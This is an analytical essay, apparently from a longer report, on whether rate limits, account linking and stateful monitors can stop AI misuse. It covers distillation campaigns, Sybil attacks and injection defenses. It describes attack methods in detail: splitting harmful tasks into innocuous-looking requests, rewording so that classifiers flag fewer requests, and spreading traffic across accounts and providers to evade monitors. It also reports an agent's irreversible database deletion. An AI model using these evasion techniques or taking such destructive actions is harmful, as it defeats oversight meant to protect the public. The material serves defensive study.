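A developer could test whether a limit helps by running the red-team evaluation of Clymer and colleagues with and without it. Their graders score each answer from no help to as much help as the unprotected model would give, so the comparison would measure how much help the red team obtained as well as how many requests it sent. If evasion takes about as long either way, the limit deserves no credit in the safety case.

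### Counting actors and effects

People who hold the middle view accept most of the sceptics' complaints, but blame the failures on how current limiters count. They would apply each limit to a real person or organization, and base it on money moved, records deleted or messages sent.

The identifier may not correspond to one person, since a person may control many accounts and an account may serve many people. OpenAI applies its limits to organizations and projects, so it may count a company's chatbot with a million users as a single customer. OpenAI advises developers to set their own limit for each user, and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that tying quotas and revocation to authenticated identities improves accountability but takes more work to manage.

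Changing the unit matters because the number of requests can be a poor measure of their effects. An agent might make a thousand requests to draft one email, or delete ten thousand records with one request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples of limits on effects for an office assistant, where the software around the agent rejects any action on more than 100 items at once, any permanent deletion, and any external email that the user hasn't confirmed. These checks run at the point of action, so they apply however many requests the agent made beforehand.

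Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this approach in *RATION*. They built a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes, and tested it mainly against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A language model first turns the user's request into rules, such as a permitted email recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a limit of three emails in total. Ordinary software then enforces the rules and keeps running totals. On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%.

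Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time on two sets of tasks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at each stage.

| Controls in force | DTap, telecom tasks | AgentDyn benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Rules on single actions, from the user's request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus limits on totals, from the user's request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
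| Plus thresholds on calls and text tokens | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Rules on single actions produced the largest reductions. Some of these rules involve no counting, such as one that allows the email to go only to a named person. Limits on totals helped a little on the telecom tasks and more than halved the remaining attacks on AgentDyn. The thresholds in the last row, which most resemble an ordinary rate limit, stopped no further attacks on the telecom tasks. Each stage's measured contribution depends on the order of the stages, but the results suggest that counting effects helps most when other rules already restrict what each action may do.

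These thresholds are also less strict than an interlock. When an agent exceeds one, the monitor holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half. However, the monitor blocks violations of the user's explicit rules outright.

An effect limit can still fail if each agent has its own. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a company with fifty purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000 under its own rate limit. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. If six agents each place one maximum order, the total reaches $300,000 without any of them breaking a limit. If all fifty do, it reaches $2.5 million. The paper proposes one budget for the whole fleet. Treating the agents' decisions as independent would understate the danger, because a single price alert or injected instruction can lead many of them to make the same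 purchase.

Even a rate limit that counted effects perfectly would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the first effect did the harm. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, let customers undo deletions made through its dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately, Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay is a better remedy because it reduces the harm per action rather than the number of actions, and gives the customer two days to notice a mistake.

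Limits on effects work only where somebody controls the system in which the effect occurs. A bank can refuse a transfer and an email server can hold a message, but a chatbot's provider cannot control what a reader does with an answer about poisons. For that kind of misuse, proponents of the middle view can offer only better ways to count each actor's queries and the filters that sceptics already prefer.

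### Where the three views disagree

The views differ on six questions, and each implies a different answer.

| Question | Supporters of rate limits | Sceptics | The middle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a provider tell that many accounts are one actor? | Often enough to make large networks of accounts expensive | Rarely in time, and new accounts replace the banned ones | Yes, if it combines evidence across accounts and limits the actor |
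| Can counting catch slow, low-volume misuse? | Partly, because delay gives people time to notice or give up | No, because the count looks like ordinary use | Only if the count covers harmful effects or suspicious requests over a long period |
| Would identity checks repair the count? | They help by making each extra account cost more | Attackers will borrow or buy identities, and a verified customer can still ask for one dangerous answer | They repair much of it if one person can't easily pass as many |
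| Does a limit that has been reached stop the traffic? | Yes, apart from small overruns | Not reliably, because providers design limits to bend for capacity and sales | Yes, if the system that carries out the action enforces the limit |
| Can traffic go round the limiter? | Seldom, if all requests pass through one gateway | Often, because an attacker looks for the unguarded route | Less often when the limit sits at the effect, where the routes meet |
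| Do limits on actions hold back a runaway agent? | Yes, because they keep the damage small until someone responds | Not when the first action does the damage | Yes, if all the agents share one limit on effects and single actions are small or reversible |

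## Can a provider tell that many accounts are one actor?

A limiter counts each account separately, so an actor with k accounts, each with a quota of q requests a month, can send kq requests a month. Lowering q doesn't solve this. If the quota drops from 1,000 to 500, an actor who wants to send 16 million requests in a month needs 32,000 accounts instead of 16,000, but every honest customer can send only half as many requests.

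The alternative is linkage, meaning evidence that lets the provider treat several accounts as one actor and hold them to one quota. Partial linkage achieves less than one might expect. If the provider links a fraction λ of the accounts, the actor can still send

(1 − λ)kq + q.

Suppose an actor has 24,000 accounts, each with a quota of q queries, and the provider links 90% of them and makes those share one quota. The other 2,400 accounts keep their own quotas, so the actor can still send 2,401q queries. To hold the actor to 10q, the provider would have to link 99.96% of the accounts.

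### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists call one actor posing as many a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers with no central owner store files or run calculations for one another. These networks guard against a hostile machine by giving the same job to several machines, which fails if one machine is posing as all of them. Douceur proved that without a trusted party to vouch for identities, one actor can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

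A computer gets information about a stranger only through messages, so two strangers can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something that one alone could not, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an actor with 50 times that participant's computing power can pass as 50 participants.

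Even that ceiling holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise the actor can pass once, free the computer and pass again under another name. AI providers check customers one by one as they sign up, so a test that takes a few minutes of effort or computing can't cap the number of accounts. Douceur found a partial solution for storage, in which a network makes each participant hold a large block of data and repeatedly requests pieces of it. This ties up the disk space for as long as the identity lasts. A monthly subscription has a similar effect, because an actor with forty accounts must pay forty fees every month.

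Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either. If three members can admit a newcomer, an actor who controls three can admit any number of new ones.

Unlike these networks, an AI provider has a central owner, but the owner still doesn't know which accounts belong to the same person. To tell customers apart, it relies in practice on card issuers, phone companies and the bodies that allocate network addresses. Douceur warned that systems relying on such outside parties can lose their protection through an apparently unrelated change, such as a privacy feature that lets machines vary their own network addresses. A trusted authority could eliminate the problem by giving each person exactly one identity, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring this, and that in practice someone has to check by hand or in person.

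The theorem is about proof, but probable evidence is often good enough for a provider. Real actors leave traces that Douceur's model omits, because they pay bills, reuse software and use every account for similar purposes.

### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, the three Chinese companies it accused in February 2026. All three targeted Claude's reasoning or its skill at coding and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which produces scores that can guide another model's training.

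Some accounts were used much more heavily than the overall average of about 670 exchanges. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it averaged between 3,400 exchanges per account (if it used 1,000) and 34,000 (if it used 100). But at 4,000 requests a minute, an account could send even 34,000 in under nine minutes, if they were short enough to stay within the token limits.

The companies used so many accounts partly because of rate limits and partly because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so they went through proxy services that resell it. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. If replacements arrive as fast as the bans, k never falls, and banning only raises the number of accounts the actor uses up.

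Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. This is the best evidence in the February disclosure that a provider can link accounts in time to matter. Still, the campaign reached 13 million exchanges, and when Anthropic launched a new Claude model in the middle of it, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic does not say how many exchanges had gone through when it first connected the accounts, so readers can't judge how late its response came.

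### What gave the accounts away

In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic noticed synchronized traffic with identical patterns across accounts that shared payment methods. An operator who spreads work evenly over many accounts tends to produce such regular traffic. Anthropic also used request metadata to trace some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Metadata in the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms corroborated some of these findings.

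The text of the requests also helped. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data. Any business might send that prompt, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at one narrow skill.

None of this evidence depends on an account exceeding a rate limit. It comes from comparing accounts, which a limiter doesn't do.

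Each signal is weak on its own, because colleagues share a company card and students share a university network. Providers have to combine them, and Bayes' rule shows how. Suppose that one pair of accounts in a million belongs to the same hidden actor, that a shared payment card is 10,000 times as common among such pairs as among others, and that closely matched timing is 500 times as common. If the two signals are independent, the odds that a pair showing both belongs to one actor are

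10⁻⁶ × 10,000 × 500 = 5,

or five to one. The card alone would give odds of only one to 100, and the timing alone one to 2,000. These numbers are invented, and the independence is doubtful. People in a small office share both a card and working hours, so multiplying the two ratios would make many innocent offices look guilty.

Large networks of accounts are easier to expose than small ones because they contain more pairs of accounts that might be carelessly linked, and a few such links can lead an investigator to the rest. A network of 24,000 accounts has about 288 million pairs, while a network of 40 has only 780. Anthropic's success against industrial campaigns is therefore weak evidence that it would catch one person with 40 accounts, which may be enough to get past a safeguard.

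### Larger campaigns, and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, describes much larger distillation campaigns. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for all three companies. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives figures for ten days of Moonshot's traffic, and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) gives them for 17 days of traffic from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The last column of the table is calculated by division.

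| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 17 days | Over 3.4 million | 273 | About 730 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit of 4,000 requests a minute would let a single customer send 5.76 million a day, nearly twice Alibaba's peak. To restrain accounts that averaged 860 requests a day, Anthropic would have to cut that limit about 6,700-fold, to less than one request a minute. Limits on text tokens and spending would take effect sooner, but no plausible tightening of the request limit would have made much difference. Moonshot's accounts averaged six requests a day, too few for any limit on single accounts to have helped.

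The content of the traffic also changed. unwire.hk reports that Alibaba's operators put the same instruction in every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. That kind of repetition makes accounts easy to link. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded live questions from their own chatbots' customers to Claude and kept its answers as training data. Customers' questions are as varied as any other chatbot traffic, so a search for repeated prompts would find much less. Anthropic still attributed these campaigns, which suggests that its other signals worked.

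SenseTime, one of the accused companies, may have had no accounts to link. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic alleges that SenseTime's training data included Claude transcripts bought from outside data vendors. A provider that traced every account to its owner would have found the vendors or their suppliers, not SenseTime.

The US government has made similar accusations. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that a White House memo of April 2026 described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". By then OpenAI had also accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation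 Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

The advisory also describes a problem that no single provider can solve. The agencies found that the companies spread their requests over several AI providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. Someone who divides a project equally among Claude, GPT and Gemini looks to each developer like a customer a third of the size, even if each developer perfectly links the accounts on its own service. The agencies therefore recommend comparing activity across providers and platforms. They also advise each provider to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one subscriber would produce. Both checks use counts as clues for investigators, which works better than using them to stop the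 traffic.

China's Commerce Ministry called the US accusations baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled US models while also calling the practice widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims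 of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

Whether distillation is legitimate is a separate question from whether one actor controlled thousands of accounts. The account figures come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February post it used the campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports to China. The agencies' advisory supports the general picture, but it may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic says it shares technical evidence with the authorities. Anthropic has good evidence that these accounts were coordinated, but outsiders cannot yet check how many there were.

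### How resellers break the count in both directions

The proxy services in these campaigns resell access to AI models through accounts or keys they have gathered, often by fraud or theft. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad.

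Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) shows where pooled accounts can come from. A hacking group that Google links to China tried to use a public script that automatically registers premium accounts, passes anti-bot checks, then cancels the subscriptions. Another group used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and shares their cost. Google notes that pooling can hide individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring.

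In August 2026 Okta described more than half a dozen advertisements for cheap AI access. One reseller said it collected cloud accounts with free introductory credit, routed each request to one of them without the customer seeing, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. A configuration mistake on its website revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta considers the Chinese-language market much larger.

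A reseller spreads each customer's requests over many accounts and puts many customers on each account. Suppose a reseller has 872 active users and 100 accounts, each user sends 100 requests a day, and the reseller distributes them evenly. Each account then sends 872 requests a day, one from each user. If one user's requests are all for help with a weapon, the provider sees 100 accounts that each made one worrying request among 871 others. A rule that suspends an account after five worrying requests in a day would never be triggered by this user alone, but it might suspend an account on which five different users each asked one odd question.

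Suspending one account in the pool barely affects the user, whose requests move to the other 99. If the provider links all 100 accounts, it can shut down the reseller, but it still doesn't know which of the 872 users made the worrying requests, and that user can go to another reseller. Linking accounts is therefore more useful against a distiller who controls the whole pool than against a dangerous customer using it. A reseller's pool can also supply distillers, because the reseller sees every prompt and answer and can sell them as training data.

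Resellers and legitimate companies' chatbots both put many users on one account, so pooling alone isn't evidence of fraud. A provider can require a legitimate company to identify its users, but a reseller has strong reasons to hide them.

Some of the companies that describe this market also sell remedies for it. Okta recommends that AI providers require passkeys, a form of login tied to a device, and sells products that support them. Fingerprint sells device identification, and its *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) argues from Anthropic's cases that such identification is needed. The report does include a useful example, in which an app studio built more than 20 dating apps on the same underlying systems and varied the names in their code to defeat checks for similar apps. Surface details are easy to vary, so shared infrastructure is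 a better place to look for links.

### What would settle the question

The public record includes only networks that somebody found, and Anthropic says that its published cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. The February and September disclosures therefore can't show what share of networks a provider misses, and that share could be very small or very large.

A provider could test how often it links accounts run by one actor by having an outside team plant some. The team would set up, say, 50 groups of accounts, each run as one actor, without telling the staff who look for linked accounts. If the staff linked 30 groups, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. The provider should report results for groups of 40 accounts separately from groups of thousands, and say how many requests each group sent before anyone linked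 it. A high detection rate for small groups within a day would support the view that parallel accounts are a manageable problem, while a high rate only for large groups, after weeks, would support sceptics of that view.

A provider can also estimate how many networks it has missed by using a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of those turn up in a second catch. Suppose that payment records expose 60 networks, timing exposes 50, and 30 appear on both lists. If the two ways of finding networks are independent, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The provider has found 80 of them, so it has missed about 20. But operators who are careless about payment are probably careless about timing too, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed networks too low.

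Providers would also have to publish how often they link honest customers by mistake. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its system flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 honest ones, so about 82% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. The provider could send the flagged accounts for further checks, but it could hardly shut them all down automatically, and every hour of checking would add to the response delay.

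## Can slow, low-volume misuse be caught by counting?

Even if a provider knew every account that each customer controls, a patient customer could spread a harmful project over weeks and hide it among ordinary requests. The limiter would count every request correctly, but the total would stay under the limit. How long the misuse could continue this way depends on how much ordinary use varies.

### How long a small excess takes to show

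Assume that a customer's ordinary requests arrive independently and at random, at an average of λ a day (a Poisson process). Over T days the expected total is λT, with a standard deviation of √(λT). Misuse at δ requests a day adds δT to the total. Measured in standard deviations, the excess is

δT / √(λT) = δ√(T/λ),

so it reaches z standard deviations after

T = z²λ/δ² days.

Alarms are often set at z = 3, because chance alone produces an excess that large about once in 740 checks. With λ = 100, an excess of 20 requests a day takes about 2 days to detect, but an excess of 2 a day takes 225 days.

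Because δ is squared, a misuser who works ten times more slowly takes a hundred times as long to detect. The slower misuser therefore sends more harmful requests before the alarm. The total is z²λ/δ, which is 45 requests at 20 a day and 450 at 2 a day. The novice in the earlier safety-case example needed 120 answers at two a day and would finish on day 60, when the excess is only about 1.5 standard deviations.

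The 225-day estimate is optimistic because the expected excess only just reaches the alarm level on that day, so the chance of an alarm is about one half. Raising the chance to 98% takes about 625 days. A provider that checked 10 million honest accounts at z = 3 would also get about 13,500 false alarms per check.

*Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2016) studies a sender who slips extra packets into someone else's network traffic while a guard watches the timing but can't read the contents. It proves that when both streams are Poisson, the total count contains everything the guard can use, so analyzing the timing more closely wouldn't help. Over a period T, in traffic that normally averages λ packets per unit of time, the sender can hide a number of packets proportional to √(λT). The guard will very probably detect a sender who adds many more.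 Quadrupling the period only doubles the number that can be hidden, so someone who never stops has to keep slowing down to stay hidden, but someone with a project of fixed size can finish it before they are likely to be detected.

The theorem also assumes that the guard knows λ exactly, but a provider doesn't. Growth of 2% in a customer's honest business adds the same two requests a day as the slow misuse, and the count alone can't separate them. If a customer misuses the model from the first day, the misuse becomes part of the baseline.

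### Why a different threshold or period doesn't help

A lower threshold mostly catches honest customers. Suppose the provider cut the daily limit to 102 requests. An honest customer who averages 100 requests a day would exceed it by chance on about 40% of days, and a customer who adds two harmful requests a day to that average would exceed it on about 47%.

A limit that applies to every user has to be high enough for the heaviest honest user. If honest users average from 10 to 1,000 requests a day, a limit of 1,000 lets someone who makes 10 ordinary requests a day add 990 harmful ones.

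Counting over a longer period reduces the effect of chance. A quota of 22,950 requests per 225 days would wrongly refuse only about one in 740 customers who average 100 a day. But it would still miss the slow misuser about half the time, and in the other half would stop them only after about 450 harmful requests. An honest customer whose workload doubled would also use up the quota on day 115 and have no service for the next 110 days.

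Slower misuse is a gain from rate limits, as their supporters claim, only where the limits cause the slowness. Published limits of thousands of requests a minute don't force anyone to slow down to two a day.

### Counting something rarer than requests

Attackers who guess passwords learned to work slowly long before language models existed. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes a network of about 8,000 hijacked devices, mostly home and small-office routers, that tried a few passwords against many accounts. In about 80% of cases, it made only one sign-in attempt per account per day. Locking an account after several failures can't catch that, and locking it after one would shut out everyone who mistypes a password. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) reports that another group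 kept its attempts low to avoid being blocked for too many failures. It got into an old test account that had no second login check.

Counting can work against such attacks if the defender counts the right thing. Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, examined eight years of remote logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They ignored the number of attempts from each machine and counted failed logins across the whole site, in batches of 100 logins. Honest users failed about 7 times per batch. Their detector keeps a running score,

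Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Yₙ − 12),

where Yₙ is the number of failures in batch n. An ordinary batch lowers the score by about 5, so chance excesses fade. An attack that adds 10 failures per batch raises it by about 5 each time. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold H, and the choice of H trades false alarms against delay.

| Alarm threshold H | Average batches between false alarms | Average batches to detect 10 extra failures per batch |
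|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 144 | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 5 |
| 30 | 99,548 | 7 |

The laboratory had about five batches a day, so with H = 20 the detector needs about a day and 50 wrong guesses to raise an alarm. Javed and Paxson found dozens of coordinated attacks, including one that lasted about six weeks. A rule that counted failures per machine would have missed them all. However, guessers who together add fewer than five failures per batch would seldom trigger the alarm. Staff also had to work out which machines had taken part, partly by hand.

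In the same records, people's login failures vary more than the simple formula assumes. If every login had the same independent chance of failing, the number of failures per batch would have a standard deviation of about 2.6. The fitted standard deviation was 4.24, which makes the variance about 2.8 times as large. If requests to an AI model were equally uneven, the 225 days would become about 620.

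Failed logins are useful to count because honest users produce few of them. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is a request that a classifier (a program that sorts requests into harmful and harmless) marks as suspicious. Suppose the classifier marks a share s of honest requests and a share h of harmful ones. The waiting time becomes

T = z²sλ/(hδ)².

With s = 1% and h = 50%, the misuser who sends two harmful requests a day can be detected after 9 days instead of 225. This is the best argument for the middle view, which is to count suspicious requests or harmful effects over a long period. But if the misuser lowers h to 2% by wording the requests so that the classifier marks fewer of them, detection takes 5,625 days, or more than 15 years.

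### Tasks split into harmless-looking requests

One way to lower h is to use a split task, a harmful task divided into requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. None of these questions was about how to build a bomb, and a handful of them would not stand out in a user's daily total.

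To measure how much such splitting helps, Brown and colleagues imagined an attacker with two models, a weak one that answers anything and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides the task and combines the strong model's answers. Uplift is the attacker's success rate minus the weak model's success rate alone.

Existing tests were unsuitable because weak models could already answer the questions or strong models didn't refuse them. The team therefore had a model write thousands of new multiple-choice questions, and kept a question if several capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% passed, which left 50 questions on biology and a smaller set on cybersecurity.

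When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. With split requests, the attacker got 50.6% right, compared with 18.7% for the best jailbreak tested. Splitting had less of an advantage over jailbreaks on some other models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it reached 46.0% and one jailbreak reached 46.7%. The weak model alone scored about as well as guessing, so some of the attacker's correct answers were luck, and answering a multiple-choice question is far easier than making a weapon. Still, each question took at most 12 requests to the strong model. For a customer who averages 100 requests a day, 12 extra in one day is 1.2 standard deviations above average.

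Content filters that judged one request at a time also did badly. Brown and colleagues scored them by AUC, the chance that a filter rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. An off-the-shelf filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of each attack raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

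### Monitors that judge a user's history

If no single request reveals an attacker's task, a monitor can judge many requests together. The simplest version reads a user's most recent requests, up to a fixed number. This worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but if the attacker sends enough ordinary requests in between, the earlier harmful ones are no longer among those the monitor reads.

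Brown and colleagues therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model evaluate them as a group. If the model classifies the user as harmful, the provider refuses that user's later requests. Because this buffer ignores when requests were made, it can catch slow misuse that a rate limit would miss, even if the misuser waits a month between requests.

The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large general-purpose model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained filter. When the buffered monitor was set to catch 90% of harmful cases, the share of its alarms that were correct stayed between 13% and 19% as harmful requests fell from one in ten to one in 4,000. For a filter that judged each request on its own, that share fell from 16% to almost nothing.

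Those figures also mean that more than 80% of the buffer's alarms were false, too many for a provider to block users automatically.

The buffer can also combine requests only if the provider files them under the same user. Someone who splits requests across parallel accounts leaves only part of the evidence in each buffer. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that switching accounts costs money and may itself look unusual.

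### Grouping requests by content instead of by account

A monitor can group similar requests instead of relying on accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes one such monitor, developed after an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked like routine defensive work. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

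The 2026 monitor first uses an ordinary filter to score each request for suspicion. It then converts the text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and places the request in a cluster with similar earlier requests from any account. When a cluster has enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Only a few requests reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

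Brown and colleagues hid split cyberattacks among ordinary conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. The table compares their monitor with one that reads each conversation separately.

| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
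| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The clusters helped in both cases, but both monitors did worse when there was more honest traffic. In a stream with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 honest ones, a 1.47% false-refusal rate means refusing about 400 honest conversations. A large provider's traffic would contain far more honest conversations for each attack.

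Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found that changes in wording could spread one attack across several clusters and delay the review, so the team changed the design to examine related clusters together. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people searching for a jailbreak tend to reuse variants across accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps against split attacks but does not fully prevent them, since someone who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces can still avoid detection.

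### A limit on every monitor of this kind

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better disguise detection would not be enough. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful program. They may belong to three strangers who need the pieces for honest work, or to one person who combines the answers on another computer. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any rule based on those records must treat both the same way, so it either refuses three honest users or lets the attack through.

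To find the best result any such rule could achieve, Sun and colleagues imagined a defender that knows more than any real provider. It has the full history of requests, knows which piece each request supplies, and has unlimited computing power. The only thing it doesn't know is who combines the answers.

This defender can stop a task for certain by refusing every request for one of its pieces. Suppose a task needs three pieces, which honest users request 10, 25 and 40 times. Blocking the first piece stops the task with the fewest honest requests refused, 10. Adding up this minimum over all the tasks gives D, the number of honest requests the defender must block to stop every task.

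Suppose the defender may block only B honest requests on average. With probability B/D it can block the cheapest piece of every task, and otherwise block nothing. The attack success rate, ASR, is then

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

No rule within the model can do better. If the attacker's request for a piece looks the same as c honest requests, any rule with a 5% chance of blocking it also has a 5% chance of blocking each of the honest requests.

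In the simplest version of the team's data, 91 tasks require 365 pieces, and one honest user asks for each piece. Stopping every task means blocking one honest request per task, so D = 91, or about 25% of the honest requests. A provider willing to block 1% of those requests has B = 3.65, and 96% of attacks succeed even with the best defense.

### What happens when people try again

A person whose request is refused can reword it and try again. If everyone may make up to R attempts, the formula becomes

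ASR = max(0, 1 − β/(d[R − (R − 1)β])).

Here β is the share of honest requests for these pieces, including repeats, that the provider blocks, and d is D as a share of such requests before any repeats. With d = 0.25 and β = 0.01, the best possible defence still lets 96% of attacks succeed at R = 1. At R = 5, the term in square brackets is 5 − 4 × 0.01 = 4.96, and the success rate is 1 − 0.01/(0.25 × 4.96), or 99.2%. The table also gives results for larger allowances.

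| Honest requests the provider may block (β) | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| 5% | 80.0% | 89.7% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 60.0% | 78.9% | 91.3% |

The number of attempts matters here because the defender must refuse all five to keep a piece from the attacker, and must then refuse honest users five times as well. If the provider can refuse 1% of requests, it can therefore completely block only about 0.2% of honest jobs. If the provider instead limits the share of honest jobs it blocks completely, f, the best success rate is max(0, 1 − f/d) for any R. At f = 1% that is 96% whether people get one attempt or fifty. The whole rise across the top row of the table therefore comes from limiting refused requests instead of completely blocked jobs.

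Another problem is that real defences often refuse one wording of a request and accept another. The attacker also learns something about what to avoid from each refusal, but the provider can't tell from it whether they stopped an attacker or an honest user.

### Ten policies, tested

Sun and colleagues also tested practical defences. Their 91 tasks were artificial cybersecurity programs that ran only on isolated computers. Commercial models refused each task when asked for it outright, but answered requests for the individual pieces. The team then collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces, each of which a model answered with working code. These "matched controls" make the test hard because a monitor can't pass it just by recognising which piece a user requested.

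The ten policies included a baseline with no defence and one with perfect knowledge of which piece each request supplied. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None stopped the attacks within those caps. The table shows five results on the main test tasks, with one attempt per piece.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests blocked |
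|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Judgment of a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Judgment against descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38%, over the cap |
| Perfect record of pieces, shared across all accounts | 0% | 22.3%, over the cap |

When the policy with perfect knowledge kept a separate record for each account, an attacker who used new accounts succeeded every time. On types of task not included in the defences' training, every policy within the caps let through at least 99% of attacks after one attempt and 100% after two.

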